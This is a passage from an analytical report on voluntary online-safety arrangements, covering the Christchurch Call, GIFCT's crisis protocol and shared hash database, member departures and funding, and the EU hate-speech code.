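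The European Partnership for Democracy's *Civil society calls on the European Parliament to condemn pressures on #Disinfo2026* (2026) points out that France and the city's development agency, GoVilnius, kept their sponsorship, and argues that sponsoring a conference does not mean agreeing with every session. The affair shows governments avoiding a public association even where it required almost nothing of them, although it did not involve a code.

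### Which cutbacks came first

Most of the platforms' retreats from the EU code came before the American political pressure, which suggests that the pressure did not cause those earlier retreats.

| Period | Retreats | US political and legal pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Before the election of 5 November 2024 | Twitter leaves the EU code; GARM closes | House committee's report on GARM; X's lawsuit |
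| From the election to 20 January 2025 | Meta announces the end of US fact-checking; Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok drop EU measures | A new administration prepares to take office |
| After 20 January 2025 | Six advertising agencies accept FTC orders; the WFA agrees not to revive GARM; three sponsors remove their logos in Vilnius | Subpoenas, visa bans, the FTC's cases and diplomatic pressure |

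Twitter left well before any of these US measures. GARM closed under the previous administration, after a private lawsuit and a congressional investigation. The House committee credits its oversight for the closure, while GARM cited the cost of the lawsuit. The committee had published its report only a month before GARM closed, so both the investigation and the lawsuit may have contributed.

The platforms' cuts of January 2025 are harder to interpret. They came before the subpoenas, the visa policy and the FTC's orders, but after the election, so companies may have acted in anticipation of them. Meta very likely had the new administration in mind when it announced the end of its fact-checking in the United States. Yet Meta cut far fewer of its European commitments than Google or Microsoft. The signatories had also asked for the code's recognition in October 2024, before the election, so they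 already knew audits were coming.

Later events also count against political pressure as the main cause. In February 2025, days after the new administration condemned Europe's content rules, 42 signatories backed the strengthened code, as The Star's *Facebook, TikTok harden EU commitment to tackle disinformation* reported. The big platforms had signed their documents in January, so this was not quite a new decision. But they could have left at any time afterwards, and Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok were still filing reports in March 2026, after a year of subpoenas and the first visa bans.

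Leaving the code might not have protected the companies. The committee subpoenaed X almost two years after X had left. But membership gave the other companies more to hand over, because each working-group meeting produced invitations, agendas and internal emails that the committee could publish.

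## The Christchurch Call and its crisis response

X left the EU disinformation code in May 2023, but almost a year later it was still on the Christchurch Call's list of supporters. No company is known to have renounced the Call since its launch in 2019. That could mean companies have kept their promises, or that the promises are too loose to give any company a reason to leave.

### The 25 commitments

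Of the Call's 25 commitments, five apply only to governments, seven only to companies, and 13 to both. Governments promise, for example, to consider new regulation and to encourage news media to cover attacks without amplifying terrorist material.

Companies' central promise in the Christchurch Call is to take measures "seeking to prevent" the upload and spread of terrorist and violent extremist content, "including its immediate and permanent removal". Companies also promise "an efficient complaints and appeals process" for users whose posts they take down. Their public reports on what they remove should be "measurable and supported by clear methodology".

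These promises are less precise than they sound, because a company that only has to seek to prevent uploads can comply and still fail to stop a video. The text does not define terrorist content, set deadlines, provide a reporting template, or give anyone the power to suspend a signatory. The 13 shared commitments are even harder to enforce, because a company can point out that governments were responsible too.

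Companies had a say in the wording. Kara Hinesley, who then worked for Twitter, later recalled a meeting at its San Francisco headquarters between Ardern's team and the companies' chief lawyers (Clark, 2024, *After the Christchurch attacks, Twitter made a deal with Jacinda Ardern*). Civil society groups had much less influence. According to Access Now, a digital rights organisation, those invited to a meeting before the launch received the text two working days in advance.

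Facebook began acting on the Call before it signed. On 14 May 2019, the day before the launch, it announced that users who broke its most serious rules would temporarily lose access to livestreaming (Hemmadi, 2019, *Canada signs pledge to tackle violent and extremist content online*). The summit probably influenced the timing, though Facebook had its own strong reasons to act after the Christchurch broadcast.

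### How the alarm works

One shared commitment is to develop a way of responding quickly after an attack, which "may require the development of a shared crisis protocol". Crisis response has become the most practical part of the Call. Companies run their protocol through GIFCT, while the Call has a separate one that also involves governments.

GIFCT's staff and members watch for attacks and tell each other what they find. In 2025 they exchanged information about 113 violent incidents, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*. Most prompted no further action. If a video or other material made by an attacker is circulating online, GIFCT's Operating Board, which includes member companies, decides whether to activate the protocol.

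GIFCT then alerts all its members, the government of the country concerned and its own Independent Advisory Committee. Members can add hashes of the attacker's material to the shared database, and other members can check uploads against them. Each company decides under its own rules what to do about a match, so removal is not automatic. GIFCT ends the activation when enough time has passed and members report that attempts to upload new versions have fallen. It then holds a debrief with governments and civil society groups.

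Companies therefore decide when the emergency begins, and it ends largely on the basis of their own figures. This is practical because they can see the uploads and governments cannot. It also protects them somewhat from political pressure to suppress other material. The government-backed protocol is less clearly limited. Witton (2023), in *Dame Jacinda Ardern's Christchurch Call grows*, reported that New Zealand used it during a long protest outside parliament, when an alternative media outlet tried to share a conspiracy video about the Christchurch attack. Such a video may well be harmful, but it is different material from an attacker's own recording of a murder.

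### From Christchurch to Buffalo

In March 2019, companies had a shared database but no agreed procedure for responding to an attack in progress. The original footage of the Christchurch attack had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it, and users uploaded copies to YouTube about once a second for the first 24 hours. GIFCT considers its improvised response a prototype for such a procedure.

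GIFCT first formally activated the protocol on 9 October 2019, when a gunman livestreamed his attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany. It did so again in May 2020 after a livestreamed shooting in Glendale, Arizona. It then did not use the protocol, its highest level of response, for two years.

On 14 May 2022 a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and broadcast the attack on Twitch, a livestreaming service. Police received a call at 2:31 p.m., according to doc.surf's *2022 Buffalo shooting*. GIFCT activated the protocol at 4:52 p.m., two hours and 21 minutes later, and ended it at 6:31 p.m. the next day. *Incident Response* (2022), GIFCT's debrief on the attack, reported that members had added about 870 "visually distinct items" in those 26 hours, about 740 images and 130 videos. Each item is a group of copies that look the same to the human eye, so the number of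 individual hashes was higher.

Members were already in contact before 4:52 p.m., so they knew about the attack during those two hours. Twitch had cut the broadcast within two minutes of the first violence, but someone had already made a copy, and members could share hashes under the protocol only after GIFCT activated it.

Accounts differ on whether the response worked. Paul Ash, who coordinated the Call for the New Zealand government, told RNZ (2022) that the new tools had kept the Buffalo video from going "viral". People all over the world had found the Christchurch footage in their feeds, he said, but "we haven't seen anything like that" this time. But Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who advises the Counter Extremism Project, said in the group's *Tech Companies Fail To Stop Buffalo Attack Video From Proliferating Online* that millions of people had already watched and shared the video.

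Both men could be right, because a video can reach millions and still spread much less than the Christchurch footage did. Each also had a position to defend. The figure of 870 counts the variants that people made and members found. It can't resolve the disagreement because, as GIFCT acknowledged, it does not show how often people viewed or shared the material. To compare the two attacks properly, outsiders would need the number of attempted uploads and views on each platform, and no one published a Buffalo figure comparable to Facebook's 1.5 million.

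A hash of a video cannot detect a link to a copy on another website. One link to the video was shared more than 12,000 times on Facebook before the company removed it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Internet Trolls Should Not Dictate the Terms of Public Exposure to Hate*. GIFCT had announced in 2021 that it would add web addresses and PDF copies of attackers' manifestos to its database, but neither was ready when the Buffalo attack took place.

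### San Diego and the limits of a fast response

On 18 May 2026, teenage gunmen killed three people at the Islamic Center of San Diego. Police received the call at 11:43 a.m. local time (10News, *Teenage gunmen in San Diego mosque shooting shared live video of attack*). GIFCT activated its protocol the next day, more than 20 hours after the call (GIFCT, 2026). The activation lasted almost 46 hours, and members added about 110 distinct items.

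GIFCT may not have been slow. The attackers streamed the shooting on a private call on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and at least three people watched, according to CBS News' *Several people watched San Diego attack live on video calls, recordings show*. A recording spread later, partly on gore websites. GIFCT responds to material that is circulating, so the delay should be measured from the recording's first public appearance, but neither GIFCT nor CBS gives that time. After an attack in Montreal a month later, on 22 June, GIFCT activated the protocol at 5:38 the next morning, according to GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2026).

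The drop from 870 items for Buffalo to 110 for San Diego has several possible explanations. Fewer people may have tried to spread the San Diego video, members may have become better at blocking it, or more of the copies may have been on services that add nothing to the database. X had left GIFCT in 2025, so any copies X found would no longer have been counted.

Livestreamed killings without a clear ideological motive may never trigger the protocol, although viewers are just as exposed to them. In *Indiana livestreamed shooting proliferates on X and Facebook*, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found video of the shooting circulating easily on both platforms without warning labels, although it probably broke both companies' rules. They could not tell whether GIFCT had activated the protocol, but suggested that if it had not, the lack of a clear ideological motive was the likely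 reason. GIFCT's published list has no entry for Indiana.

### More activations

GIFCT activated its framework 35 times between 2019 and the end of 2025, including 14 times in 2025. The pace has since doubled. The table uses the list in GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity*. The table's last column counts only activations that let members share hashes of an attacker's material.

| Year | Activations | With hash sharing |
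|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 2 |
| 2020 | 1 | 1 |
| 2021 | 3 | 0 |
| 2022 | 7 | 3 |
| 2023 | 3 | 1 |
| 2024 | 5 | 4 |
| 2025 | 14 | 2 |
| 2026, to 10 November | 28 | 10 |

Much of the increase comes from changes in what GIFCT counts. At first the framework had a single level, for attacks like Christchurch. In 2021 GIFCT added one level for other material made by attackers, such as photographs, and another for events whose online element was unclear. It replaced all three levels in September 2025, after a review that also covered AI-generated content and people who radicalise themselves.

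GIFCT (2025) describes the new types. A Perpetrator Content Incident covers material the attacker has made, and is the only type that opens hash sharing. A Digital Footprint Incident covers an attacker who had a significant online presence but did not record the attack. An Incident Advisory covers confused or drawn-out events. Twelve of the 14 activations in 2025 involved no hash sharing, so GIFCT was mostly passing on information rather than helping members block a video.

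The ten cases of attacker-made content in 2026 outnumbered those of the previous three years combined. They are harder to attribute to new definitions, since GIFCT had shared hashes for similar cases before. More attackers may be filming themselves, or GIFCT may be noticing more of them and acting more readily. Either way, the number of activations does not show that less of the material reached the public.

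Hash counts are no better a measure of spread. At the end of 2025 the database held 119,764 hashes labelled for a killing in Udaipur, India, in 2022, compared with 90,772 for Christchurch, 46,280 for Buffalo and three for a bank shooting in Louisville, Kentucky. The higher count for Udaipur does not show that its video spread more widely than the Christchurch one, because the counts depend on how many versions people made, how many of those versions members found and how diligently they submitted them.

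### Who checked the promises

The Christchurch Call Advisory Network, a network of civil society groups, is supposed to advise on how signatories carry out their commitments. Its more than 50 members are volunteers. New Zealand and France, two of the governments it might need to criticise, paid for its part-time administrator.

In 2022 the network began its first independent evaluation, sending questionnaires to a sample of governments and companies and doing its own research. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Withdrawal from Christchurch Call Advisory Network (CCAN)* (2023), senior staff in governments and companies objected strongly to the finished reports on individual governments. The network was told that if it published them, some countries would refuse to deal with it and relations with others would become "more senior, more formal and more strained". Most of its members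 voted to withhold the reports. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, left in protest on 9 November 2023.

The Christchurch Call Advisory Network did publish a 20-page evaluation that month, the *Christchurch Call evaluation report* (2023). A library summary describes it as a pilot study of how the commitments had shaped signatories' policies, and credits the Call with being an "influential global convening body". The two accounts are consistent if the network published general findings but withheld its judgements on particular governments. The Internet Governance Project is a former member with a grievance, but it also praised the good faith of France and New Zealand, which makes its account more believable.

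The episode matters because the Call has no other independent check. Its founders had consulted supporters about their progress in late 2020, but founders want their project to succeed. Members of the network faced a difficult choice, since they might have lost the access that made their advice useful if they had published. Once the network had given way, though, signatories knew they could block an unwelcome assessment by threatening to stop talking to members.

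The promise to review algorithms is especially hard to check. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Update on the Christchurch Call to Eliminate Terrorist and Violent Extremist Content* (2023) told New Zealand's cabinet that social media companies had made "substantial efforts" to improve their recommendation systems, but that the effects were difficult to understand without independent study. It also warned that industry layoffs had left fewer resources for new projects.

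### Twitter's new owner and two empty seats

Twitter's layoffs had already damaged one such project. In September 2022 New Zealand announced a partnership with Twitter, Microsoft and the US government to study how algorithms affect users. Weeks later Elon Musk bought Twitter and dismissed the specialists involved. Markus Luczak-Roesch, an information systems researcher quoted by the NZ Herald, wrote that "the entire team the New Zealand government was planning to work with disappeared."

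In November copies of the Christchurch video circulated on Twitter, and New Zealand's government had to ask the company to delete them, according to The New Daily's *NZ asks Twitter to remove Christchurch terror streams* (2022). Ardern said relations with the company were in "unknown territory". In December Macron met Musk and announced that Twitter would stay in the Call. New Zealand welcomed this, and Ash called Twitter a "strong, committed supporter".

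That commitment looked weaker in April 2024. After a bishop was stabbed during a livestreamed church service in Sydney, Australia's online safety regulator ordered X and Meta to remove the video. Meta complied quickly. X blocked the video in Australia but refused to remove it worldwide, arguing that one country's regulator should not decide what people elsewhere can see. The argument has some legal force, but X had signed a pledge of "immediate and permanent removal" that did not mention borders. The Call's secretariat said it was "deeply concerned" about the attack and the spread of the footage, and offered Australian officials its support, but it had no procedure for dealing with X.

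Other large signatories had meanwhile lost some interest. Google and Meta sent nobody to the Call's summit in Paris in November 2023, and Macron told the BBC that "they don't want to play anymore". Missing a meeting breaks none of the 25 commitments, and both companies remained active in GIFCT, but attending was one of the easiest ways to show support.

OpenAI and Anthropic joined at the same summit, together with Discord and Vimeo. The Call's text was written mainly for services where people upload and share videos. Much of it had little bearing on chatbots, so joining probably required few changes from the two AI developers. Participants also pledged to examine how terrorists might misuse generative AI, and supporters promised US$1.3 million in money and technical help for the Call's research on algorithms. Anthropic went further in 2025 by joining GIFCT, which has entry requirements.

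### The foundation and the United States

For its first five years, the Call depended heavily on the New Zealand government. In 2023 the prime minister proposed spending up to NZ$625,000 over two budget years to speed up its work and support Ardern, who had left office, as an unpaid special envoy (Office of the Prime Minister, *The Prime Minister's Special Envoy for the Christchurch Call*, 2023).

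In May 2024 New Zealand and France announced that a non-governmental organisation, the Christchurch Call Foundation, would take over the Call. The foundation is based in Wellington, and Ardern is its patron. Scoop reported that New Zealand's public funding ended on 30 June. The move made the Call less vulnerable to a change of government in one small country, but it made the secretariat dependent on donors.

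The largest known grant, recorded in Hewlett Foundation's *Christchurch Call Foundation* (2024), was US$1 million over two years and ended in September 2026. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *The Christchurch Call Foundation* lists a one-year grant from December 2024 and a two-year grant from March 2026, without giving amounts. The foundation therefore has some support until early 2028, for work that now includes AI and preventing radicalisation. A review in AEI's *Online Violent Content After Five Years of the Christchurch Call* had already criticised a "creep in scope".

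The US government's position has changed at least once. The first Trump administration declined to sign in 2019, citing free speech, but by April 2024 the United States was among more than 50 countries supporting the Call. It does not appear to have said publicly whether it still supports it. In January 2026, the White House's *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) ordered departures from bodies the president considered contrary to American interests. Because the Call is a non-binding pledge, the United States could stop taking part without an order or announcement.

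### Kept, or merely cheap

Companies have clearly kept their promise to build a crisis response. GIFCT had no agreed procedure before Christchurch, and it now has one with dates, criteria and a public record. It is less certain how much credit the Call deserves, because GIFCT and its database predate it by two years and the attack alone might have persuaded companies to act. But regular summits probably helped, because they gave companies a deadline and an audience.

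The platforms' record on removing content is mixed, as the Buffalo links and the Indiana video show, and outsiders cannot judge the work on algorithms. Even good performance would not prove that the pledge changed much, because few users or advertisers want to see a recording of a massacre and most large platforms would ban it anyway. The Call therefore requires far less commercial or political sacrifice than a code that covers legal but misleading posts.

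Companies also act partly in response to law. Rob Nicholls, a researcher at the University of New South Wales, said that Australia's rules on violent material were "effectively the government response to the Christchurch Call". He attributed Meta's cooperation over the Sydney video to its $1.6 billion business in Australia. If he is right, the Call may have had its strongest effect by encouraging governments to pass laws that companies could not ignore.

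X is the best test of what membership in the Call requires. Under Musk, it left the EU code, which required detailed reports, and later GIFCT, which expects members to publish transparency reports and uphold human rights. But it could stay in the Call even while refusing to take down a video worldwide.

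## The shared database of terrorist content

GIFCT's members share a database of hashes that helps them recognise terrorist images, videos and documents. Only members that have signed an information-sharing agreement can use it. X lost access to the database when it left GIFCT in 2025, whereas it had lost no such tool when it left the EU disinformation code. If practical benefits keep companies in a voluntary arrangement, GIFCT should retain members better than a code that consists only of promises.

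### How matching works

When a moderator at a video service finds an execution film made by the Islamic State group, the service computes a hash of the file and labels it by type of content. If the film meets GIFCT's criteria, the service adds the hash to the database. The film and the details of the user who posted it stay with the service.

Later, somebody uploads a copy to another member's platform. That platform computes the file's hash and compares it with those in the database. If it finds a match, an employee reviews the file, and the platform decides under its own rules what to do. GIFCT's report for 2025 describes this sequence, but GIFCT lets each company decide how to use the database, so a company could presumably skip the human review. Members can use only some of the hashes, and according to GIFCT (2022), they need not use the database at all.

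The database contains two kinds of hash, according to *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism*, a staff article by GIFCT's director of technology (Thorley, 2023). Cryptographic hashes, such as MD5, match only identical files. They almost never produce a false match, but changing a single pixel defeats them. Perceptual hashes, such as PDQ and PhotoDNA, are similar for similar pictures, so they can find copies that someone has cropped, compressed or marked with a logo. However, they take more computing power and produce more errors.

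A simplified form of perceptual hashing shrinks a picture to a grid of four by four squares, then records 1 for each square that is brighter than the picture's average and 0 for each of the others. This gives a hash of 16 bits. Two pictures match if the number of bits that differ is no higher than a chosen threshold, so a picture can still match after small edits.

| Picture | Hash | Bits that differ from the original |
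|---|---|---|
| Original frame from a terrorist video | 1100 1100 0011 0011 | 0 |
| Copy with a logo and altered contrast | 1101 1100 0011 0010 | 2 |
| Unrelated photograph of a beach | 1110 1000 0111 0110 | 5 |

With a threshold of 3, the system matches the edited copy but not the beach. Raising the threshold to 5 would also catch copies with heavier edits, but the system would then report the beach as terrorist material.

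Loosening the threshold quickly increases false matches. If the bits of unrelated pictures were as random as coin tosses, (1 + 16 + 120 + 560) ÷ 65,536 of all comparisons, or 1.1%, would differ by 3 bits or fewer. Raising the threshold to 5 increases this to 10.5%. Even 1.1% would be too high in practice, because a platform comparing one holiday photograph with 408,000 items would get more than 4,000 false matches. Real systems therefore use much longer hashes (PDQ's have 256 bits), which tolerate small edits while keeping chance matches rare. Each company can still set its own threshold, so two members using the same database may get different results.

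A correct match can also mislead, because a hash contains no information about why someone posted a file. A news report may include the same footage as a propaganda channel, and a person has to look at the post to tell them apart.

Thorley also admitted that hashing was an "imperfect solution" and that the database could not yet handle audio. He noted signs that AI could reverse-engineer some types of hash and so partly reconstruct the original picture. GIFCT's report for 2024 called this "extremely difficult", but its report for 2025 stated that it "cannot" be done. Thorley's account makes the 2024 wording more believable.

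### A music video in the database

In 2022 a member noticed that two hashes in the database matched a music video that GIFCT described as "not violent, graphic, or explicit". The member reported the problem through the database's feedback tool, and the company that had added the hashes rechecked and removed them.

The hashes were accurate, but they belonged to a video that should never have been in the database. A stricter threshold would not have prevented this mistake, because every exact copy would still have matched. The tolerance for small edits would have made it worse by matching altered copies too. GIFCT did not report whether any platform had removed the video because of the two hashes.

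Meta made a similar mistake in its own collection of hashes, which is separate from GIFCT's, and this one did affect users. According to Meta's *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Third Quarter 2022* (2022), employees had wrongly added harmless videos to the collection, and Instagram removed copies of them as terrorist content. Instagram's count of such content rose from 1.9 million items to 2.2 million in three months, which Meta attributed to this error. Meta eventually restored the videos. A few wrong entries can evidently affect a very large number of posts when a platform matches them automatically.

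Nobody outside the companies can say how common bad entries are in GIFCT's database. By late 2022, a second company had commented on 34,014 hashes, or 1.63% of the total, and the comments on 6% of these indicated that the content did not meet GIFCT's criteria. GIFCT also reported the disputed hashes as 0.097% of the whole database, which is far too reassuring because it would be accurate only if every hash without a second company's comment were correct. The 6% could be too high, because members may be more likely to comment on entries that look wrong, and GIFCT warned against applying it to the rest of the database.

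In 2022, GIFCT asked several members to check random samples of the hashes they had added. They reported no significant problems, only a "very small number" of wrong labels and even fewer entries that did not belong in the database. But the companies were checking their own work, and GIFCT published no error rate. The members also found that errors were only slightly more common among hashes that other members had commented on. Most of the disputes may have been about borderline cases, or many errors may have remained among the hashes nobody had disputed.

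GIFCT cannot settle the matter because it never receives the original files. Some companies cannot either, because they delete removed posts after a certain period to comply with privacy law. GIFCT generally keeps the hashes anyway, so that members can recognise the same file if someone uploads it again. Keeping them is sensible for catching terrorist videos, but it means nobody can check some entries until another copy of the file appears.

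Members have checked few of one another's entries since then. About 2% of hashes had feedback at the end of both 2024 and 2025. GIFCT reported that the "vast majority" of comments agreed with the entry, but no longer gave a percentage. Checking another company's hashes takes a moderator's time and benefits every member, so each company has a reason to leave it to the others.

### What the database contains

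At the end of 2025, the database held about 2.4 million hashes. These represented about 408,000 distinct items, since many hashes came from variants of the same image or video. The table compares these totals with those in GIFCT's reports for 2022 and 2024.

| | 2022 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes | 2.1 million | 2.3 million | 2.4 million |
| Distinct items | 370,000 | 408,000 | 408,000 |
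| Images | 280,000 | 330,000 | 329,000 |
| Videos | 90,000 | 78,000 | 79,000 |
| Texts | 200 | 200 | 200 |

In 2025 the number of hashes grew by about 123,500, but the number of distinct items did not change. Members may have added mostly new variants of material already in the database, or they may have removed about as many items as they added. GIFCT's report for 2025 uses the same figure for the hashes members added and for the growth of the total. Both can be right only if members removed almost nothing, so GIFCT is probably reporting the net change and omitting removals.

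GIFCT has also been slow to add texts to the database. It extended its criteria to attackers' manifestos after 2021 and planned to add terrorist publications in 2023, but the database had only about 200 texts at the end of 2025.

The criteria first covered images and videos from organisations on a United Nations sanctions list that includes al-Qaeda and Islamic State. After the Christchurch attack, GIFCT added footage made by attackers. About 13% of the hashes now come from GIFCT's responses to particular attacks. In 2025, members shared hashes for two attacks, which added about 6,750, or around 5% of that year's increase. Most of the database's growth therefore comes from ordinary propaganda.

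Of the hashes labelled by type of behaviour, 76% concern the glorification of terrorist acts, 16% graphic violence, 6% recruitment and instruction, and 2% imminent threats. Glorification is probably the hardest to judge, because GIFCT's definition includes material that "praises" or "condones" an attack. The criteria limit the risk to ordinary users by covering only content produced by an attacker or by a terrorist or violent extremist group. A supporter's own post praising an attack should not qualify, though each platform may still remove it under its own rules.

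GIFCT does not publish how many hashes members remove, which members act on matches, how many users appeal after a match or how often they succeed. It listed 23 names as database users at the end of 2025, but some were still connecting their systems, and the list counted Facebook, Instagram and Meta separately. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of GIFCT's 39 members check uploads against the database or how many terrorist videos it has stopped.

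Appeals matter because one company's mistake can lead another to remove a post. The user can appeal only to the platform that removed the post and may never learn which company supplied the hash. If the appeal succeeds, the platform can leave feedback in the database, but the company that added the hash decides whether to delete it. Other members may keep matching the same file in the meantime.

### Who pays

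For most of its history, GIFCT depended on its founders' money. The magazine WIRED found that Microsoft, Google and Meta each gave at least $4 million between 2020 and 2022. Twitter, the fourth founder, gave $600,000, and most other members gave nothing.

Members that paid nothing were free riders, because they benefited from the database without helping to fund it. There were good reasons to tolerate them. One more company using the database adds little to its cost, and a small service may contribute hashes that larger ones need. The founders also benefit when small services remove terrorist videos, because people often post links to those videos on the large platforms. But an organisation that depends on donations from three companies can hardly risk offending them.

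At the end of 2021 GIFCT began suggesting contributions based on each company's revenue, but these remained voluntary. It made dues compulsory in 2025, and its *Membership* states that every member now pays according to its tier. Seven platforms joined that year and only X left, so dues did not drive away large numbers of members.

The next table compares the accounts for 2024 and 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
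|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $3,207,500 | $3,760,921 |
| Total spending | $3,305,731 | $3,239,223 |
| Member support | $1,117,713 | $1,226,367 |
| Administration and operations | $967,692 | $879,937 |
| Academic research network | $489,000 | $391,669 |
| Events and outside partners | $366,538 | $347,193 |
| Incident response and the database | $183,753 | $215,588 |
| Working groups | $119,960 | $115,642 |
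| Fundraising | $61,074 | $62,827 |

Contributions rose by 17% in the first year of compulsory dues. Some of the increase may have come from non-members, because the 2025 total includes outside money. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) mentions a grant from a German foundation, the Konrad Adenauer Stiftung, for a report on AI. The 2025 total was still below the average of at least $4 million a year that the three large founders alone gave between 2020 and 2022. GIFCT's income has apparently fallen even though it has gained members. The accounts do not show how much of the money still comes from the founders.

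In 2025 GIFCT spent $215,588 on incident response and the database together, less than 7% of its total spending. That is surprisingly little for the two tools it most often presents as its main achievements. But it doesn't prove neglect, because some of the staff who help companies use the database may be paid from the member support budget, and members themselves pay for most of the computing and moderation.

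GIFCT could probably afford to spend more on checking the database. In 2025 it took in about $522,000 more than it spent, well over twice the combined budget for incident response and the database. An independent check of a sample of hashes would be a reasonable use of some of that surplus, although a small non-profit needs reserves and GIFCT had overspent by about $98,000 the year before. Companies would also have to let the reviewers see the original files, which may be a bigger obstacle than the money.

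### TikTok's long wait

GIFCT has six entry criteria. A company must publicly prohibit terrorist activity, handle users' reports and appeals, and be interested in new technical tools. It must also publish regular transparency reports, commit to human rights, and support civil society groups that work against extremism. Many applicants need help to meet the criteria, and for years GIFCT paid a partner organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, to provide it.

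TikTok had taken part in that programme by September 2022 (Southey, 2022, *Announcing Tech Against Terrorism's Newest Member*). It was also listed as a participant in GIFCT's working groups for 2022 and 2023. But two abstentions blocked its application to join GIFCT in 2023, according to WIRED.

The founders controlled the board at the time, and two of them, Meta and YouTube, compete directly with TikTok in short videos and the advertising around them. Rivalry may have decided the vote, but so may TikTok's Chinese ownership, which had made it politically controversial in the United States, where GIFCT is based. Still, a body that admits companies according to published criteria looks much less impartial if an applicant's competitors can keep it out.

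Keeping TikTok out also disadvantaged the other members, because the same videos move between platforms. TikTok's *Combatting extremism and radicalisation* (2025) reports that the company removed more than 6.5 million videos in the first half of 2025 under its rules on violent and hateful organisations. Those rules are broader than GIFCT's criteria, so only some of these videos would have qualified for the database, but even a small share could have added a useful number of hashes.

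TikTok announced its GIFCT membership on 19 November 2025. GIFCT did not yet list it as a database user at the end of the year, which is unsurprising after only six weeks. None of the other six platforms that joined in 2025 was listed either.

### X's departure

While TikTok was waiting to join GIFCT, the organization had to decide what to do about X, a founding member whose cooperation had become doubtful under Elon Musk. According to WIRED, the founders chose not to expel it.

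There was a reasonable case for patience with X, because expelling it would have deprived it of hashes that helped it find terrorist videos, and deprived other members of any hashes X might have added. Removal from GIFCT is therefore a heavier penalty than removal from the Australian disinformation code, but it is also harder to justify, because it could harm the platform's users by making terrorist content easier to find.

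Keeping X also risked undermining the yearly reviews GIFCT had introduced in 2022 to check that existing members still met the entry criteria, because such reviews mean little if a powerful member has nothing to fear from them. The founders' treatment of X also contrasts with TikTok's experience.

GIFCT has excluded companies in other circumstances. When it took over the database from Meta in 2022, five companies were using it without being GIFCT members. GIFCT let them keep their access only if they began applying for membership, and all five lost it. But cutting off companies that had never joined was easier than expelling a founder.

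X left GIFCT's board in 2024 but remained a member, and GIFCT still listed it as a database user at the end of that year. X left GIFCT altogether in 2025. The only public explanation is GIFCT's statement that X wanted "to focus on its internal trust and safety efforts". Dues became compulsory the same year, but they would have been small for a company of X's size, and there is no evidence that money was the reason. Musk's general dislike of outside bodies that influence moderation is a more plausible motive, although X stayed in GIFCT for more than two years after he bought the company.

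X's exit shows that a large company may leave GIFCT even though the database is useful. A platform with its own detection systems can do without the database more easily than a small service can, and GIFCT cannot make it compensate others for the loss when it leaves. But X is the only founder to leave in more than eight years, and it stayed in GIFCT for about two years after leaving the EU code. The database may have helped delay its departure, and so may the fact that GIFCT demanded little of a member that did not want to take part.

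### Anthropic's entry

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, joined GIFCT the same year X left. An AI developer has less obvious use for the database than a video platform. Hash matching can recognise a known propaganda image that a user uploads to a chatbot, but not newly generated text or pictures, because there is no earlier copy to match. GIFCT did not list Anthropic as a database user at the end of 2025.

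The other benefits of membership probably matter more to such a company. GIFCT gives its members briefings and research on how extremists operate, and in 2025 a GIFCT working group studied how extremists use AI for recruitment and propaganda. GIFCT has also drafted an agreement that would let members' investigators exchange information other than hashes. Such exchanges could help an AI developer learn from other members about a dangerous user or a new tactic.

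Membership requires more of Anthropic than signing the Christchurch Call did, because the company has to pay dues and meet the entry criteria. Those criteria cover terrorism, users' appeals and public reporting, but not how a company tests a model before release or what it must do if the model proves dangerous.

### The case against the founders

Critics of GIFCT object that the database is secret, so a few companies can influence what people see on many platforms while the public cannot check the entries. They also object that the founders control the organisation that is supposed to supervise the database. Human rights groups worry in particular that platforms will remove lawful speech, such as news reports or evidence of war crimes, and that nobody outside will notice.

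GIFCT's advisers have supported parts of this case. A 2021 human rights assessment, which GIFCT commissioned from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, recommended expanding the board beyond the founders and working with outsiders to develop figures on how members use the database. In 2022 GIFCT put off the second recommendation for "further consideration", and its reports for 2024 and 2025 contained no figures on the number of matches or what members did about them.

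A later review had somewhat more success. In 2024, researchers from START, an American terrorism research centre, examined the database with members and outside experts and recommended ways to make it more transparent and accurate. GIFCT (2025) promised to implement recommendations from the review. The level of feedback on hashes, which GIFCT hoped to improve, was still about 2% at the end of that year.

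GIFCT has a reasonable case for keeping the hashes secret, because extremists could otherwise edit a video until it no longer matched. Thorley argued that reporting on how members use the database raises privacy and security problems, and requires legal analysis and new research methods. But these arguments mainly justify withholding the hashes and information about individual users. GIFCT could publish the number of removals, or the share of matches that moderators rejected, without helping anyone evade detection.

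It has become more open in other ways. Since 2022 it has published a breakdown of the database by type of content, and it has disclosed embarrassing facts, such as the mistake over the music video.

The reply to criticism of founder control is stronger than it was a few years ago. The board revised GIFCT's rules in 2024, and members elected Discord and Twitch to the board for 2026. GIFCT's *2025* (2025), a review of the year, presents this as carrying out the human rights assessment's recommendation. The two companies have experience with livestreaming and online communities, and as board members they can question the founders' decisions.

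The change is limited, however. Under GIFCT's *Governance*, founding members Meta, Microsoft and YouTube keep three of the board's five seats, while up to two other members serve for a year at a time. Civil society groups and governments sit on a separate Independent Advisory Committee, which can only give advice, and the board reviews and updates the committee's membership. In GIFCT's report for 2025, the committee's chair, Jonathan Russell, wrote that its members were "unanimous" in wanting more dynamic exchanges with the board.

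The board's chair has also stayed with the founders, passing from Microsoft in 2024 to YouTube in 2025 and Meta in 2026.

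## Hate speech and child-abuse images: two arrangements companies stayed in

X left the EU's disinformation code but stayed in its hate-speech code. Several large companies also said they would keep checking private messages for child-abuse images in 2026, after the EU law that allowed this had expired. Both arrangements concern material that is already illegal, so companies give up less by taking part than by promising to act against legal but misleading posts.

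### How outsiders test the hate-speech code

The European Commission agreed the Code of Conduct on Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube in May 2016. The Commission's *The EU Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* lists eight services that joined later, from Instagram in 2018 to Twitch in 2022. All 12 signed the revised code, which formally became part of the Digital Services Act framework on 20 January 2025.

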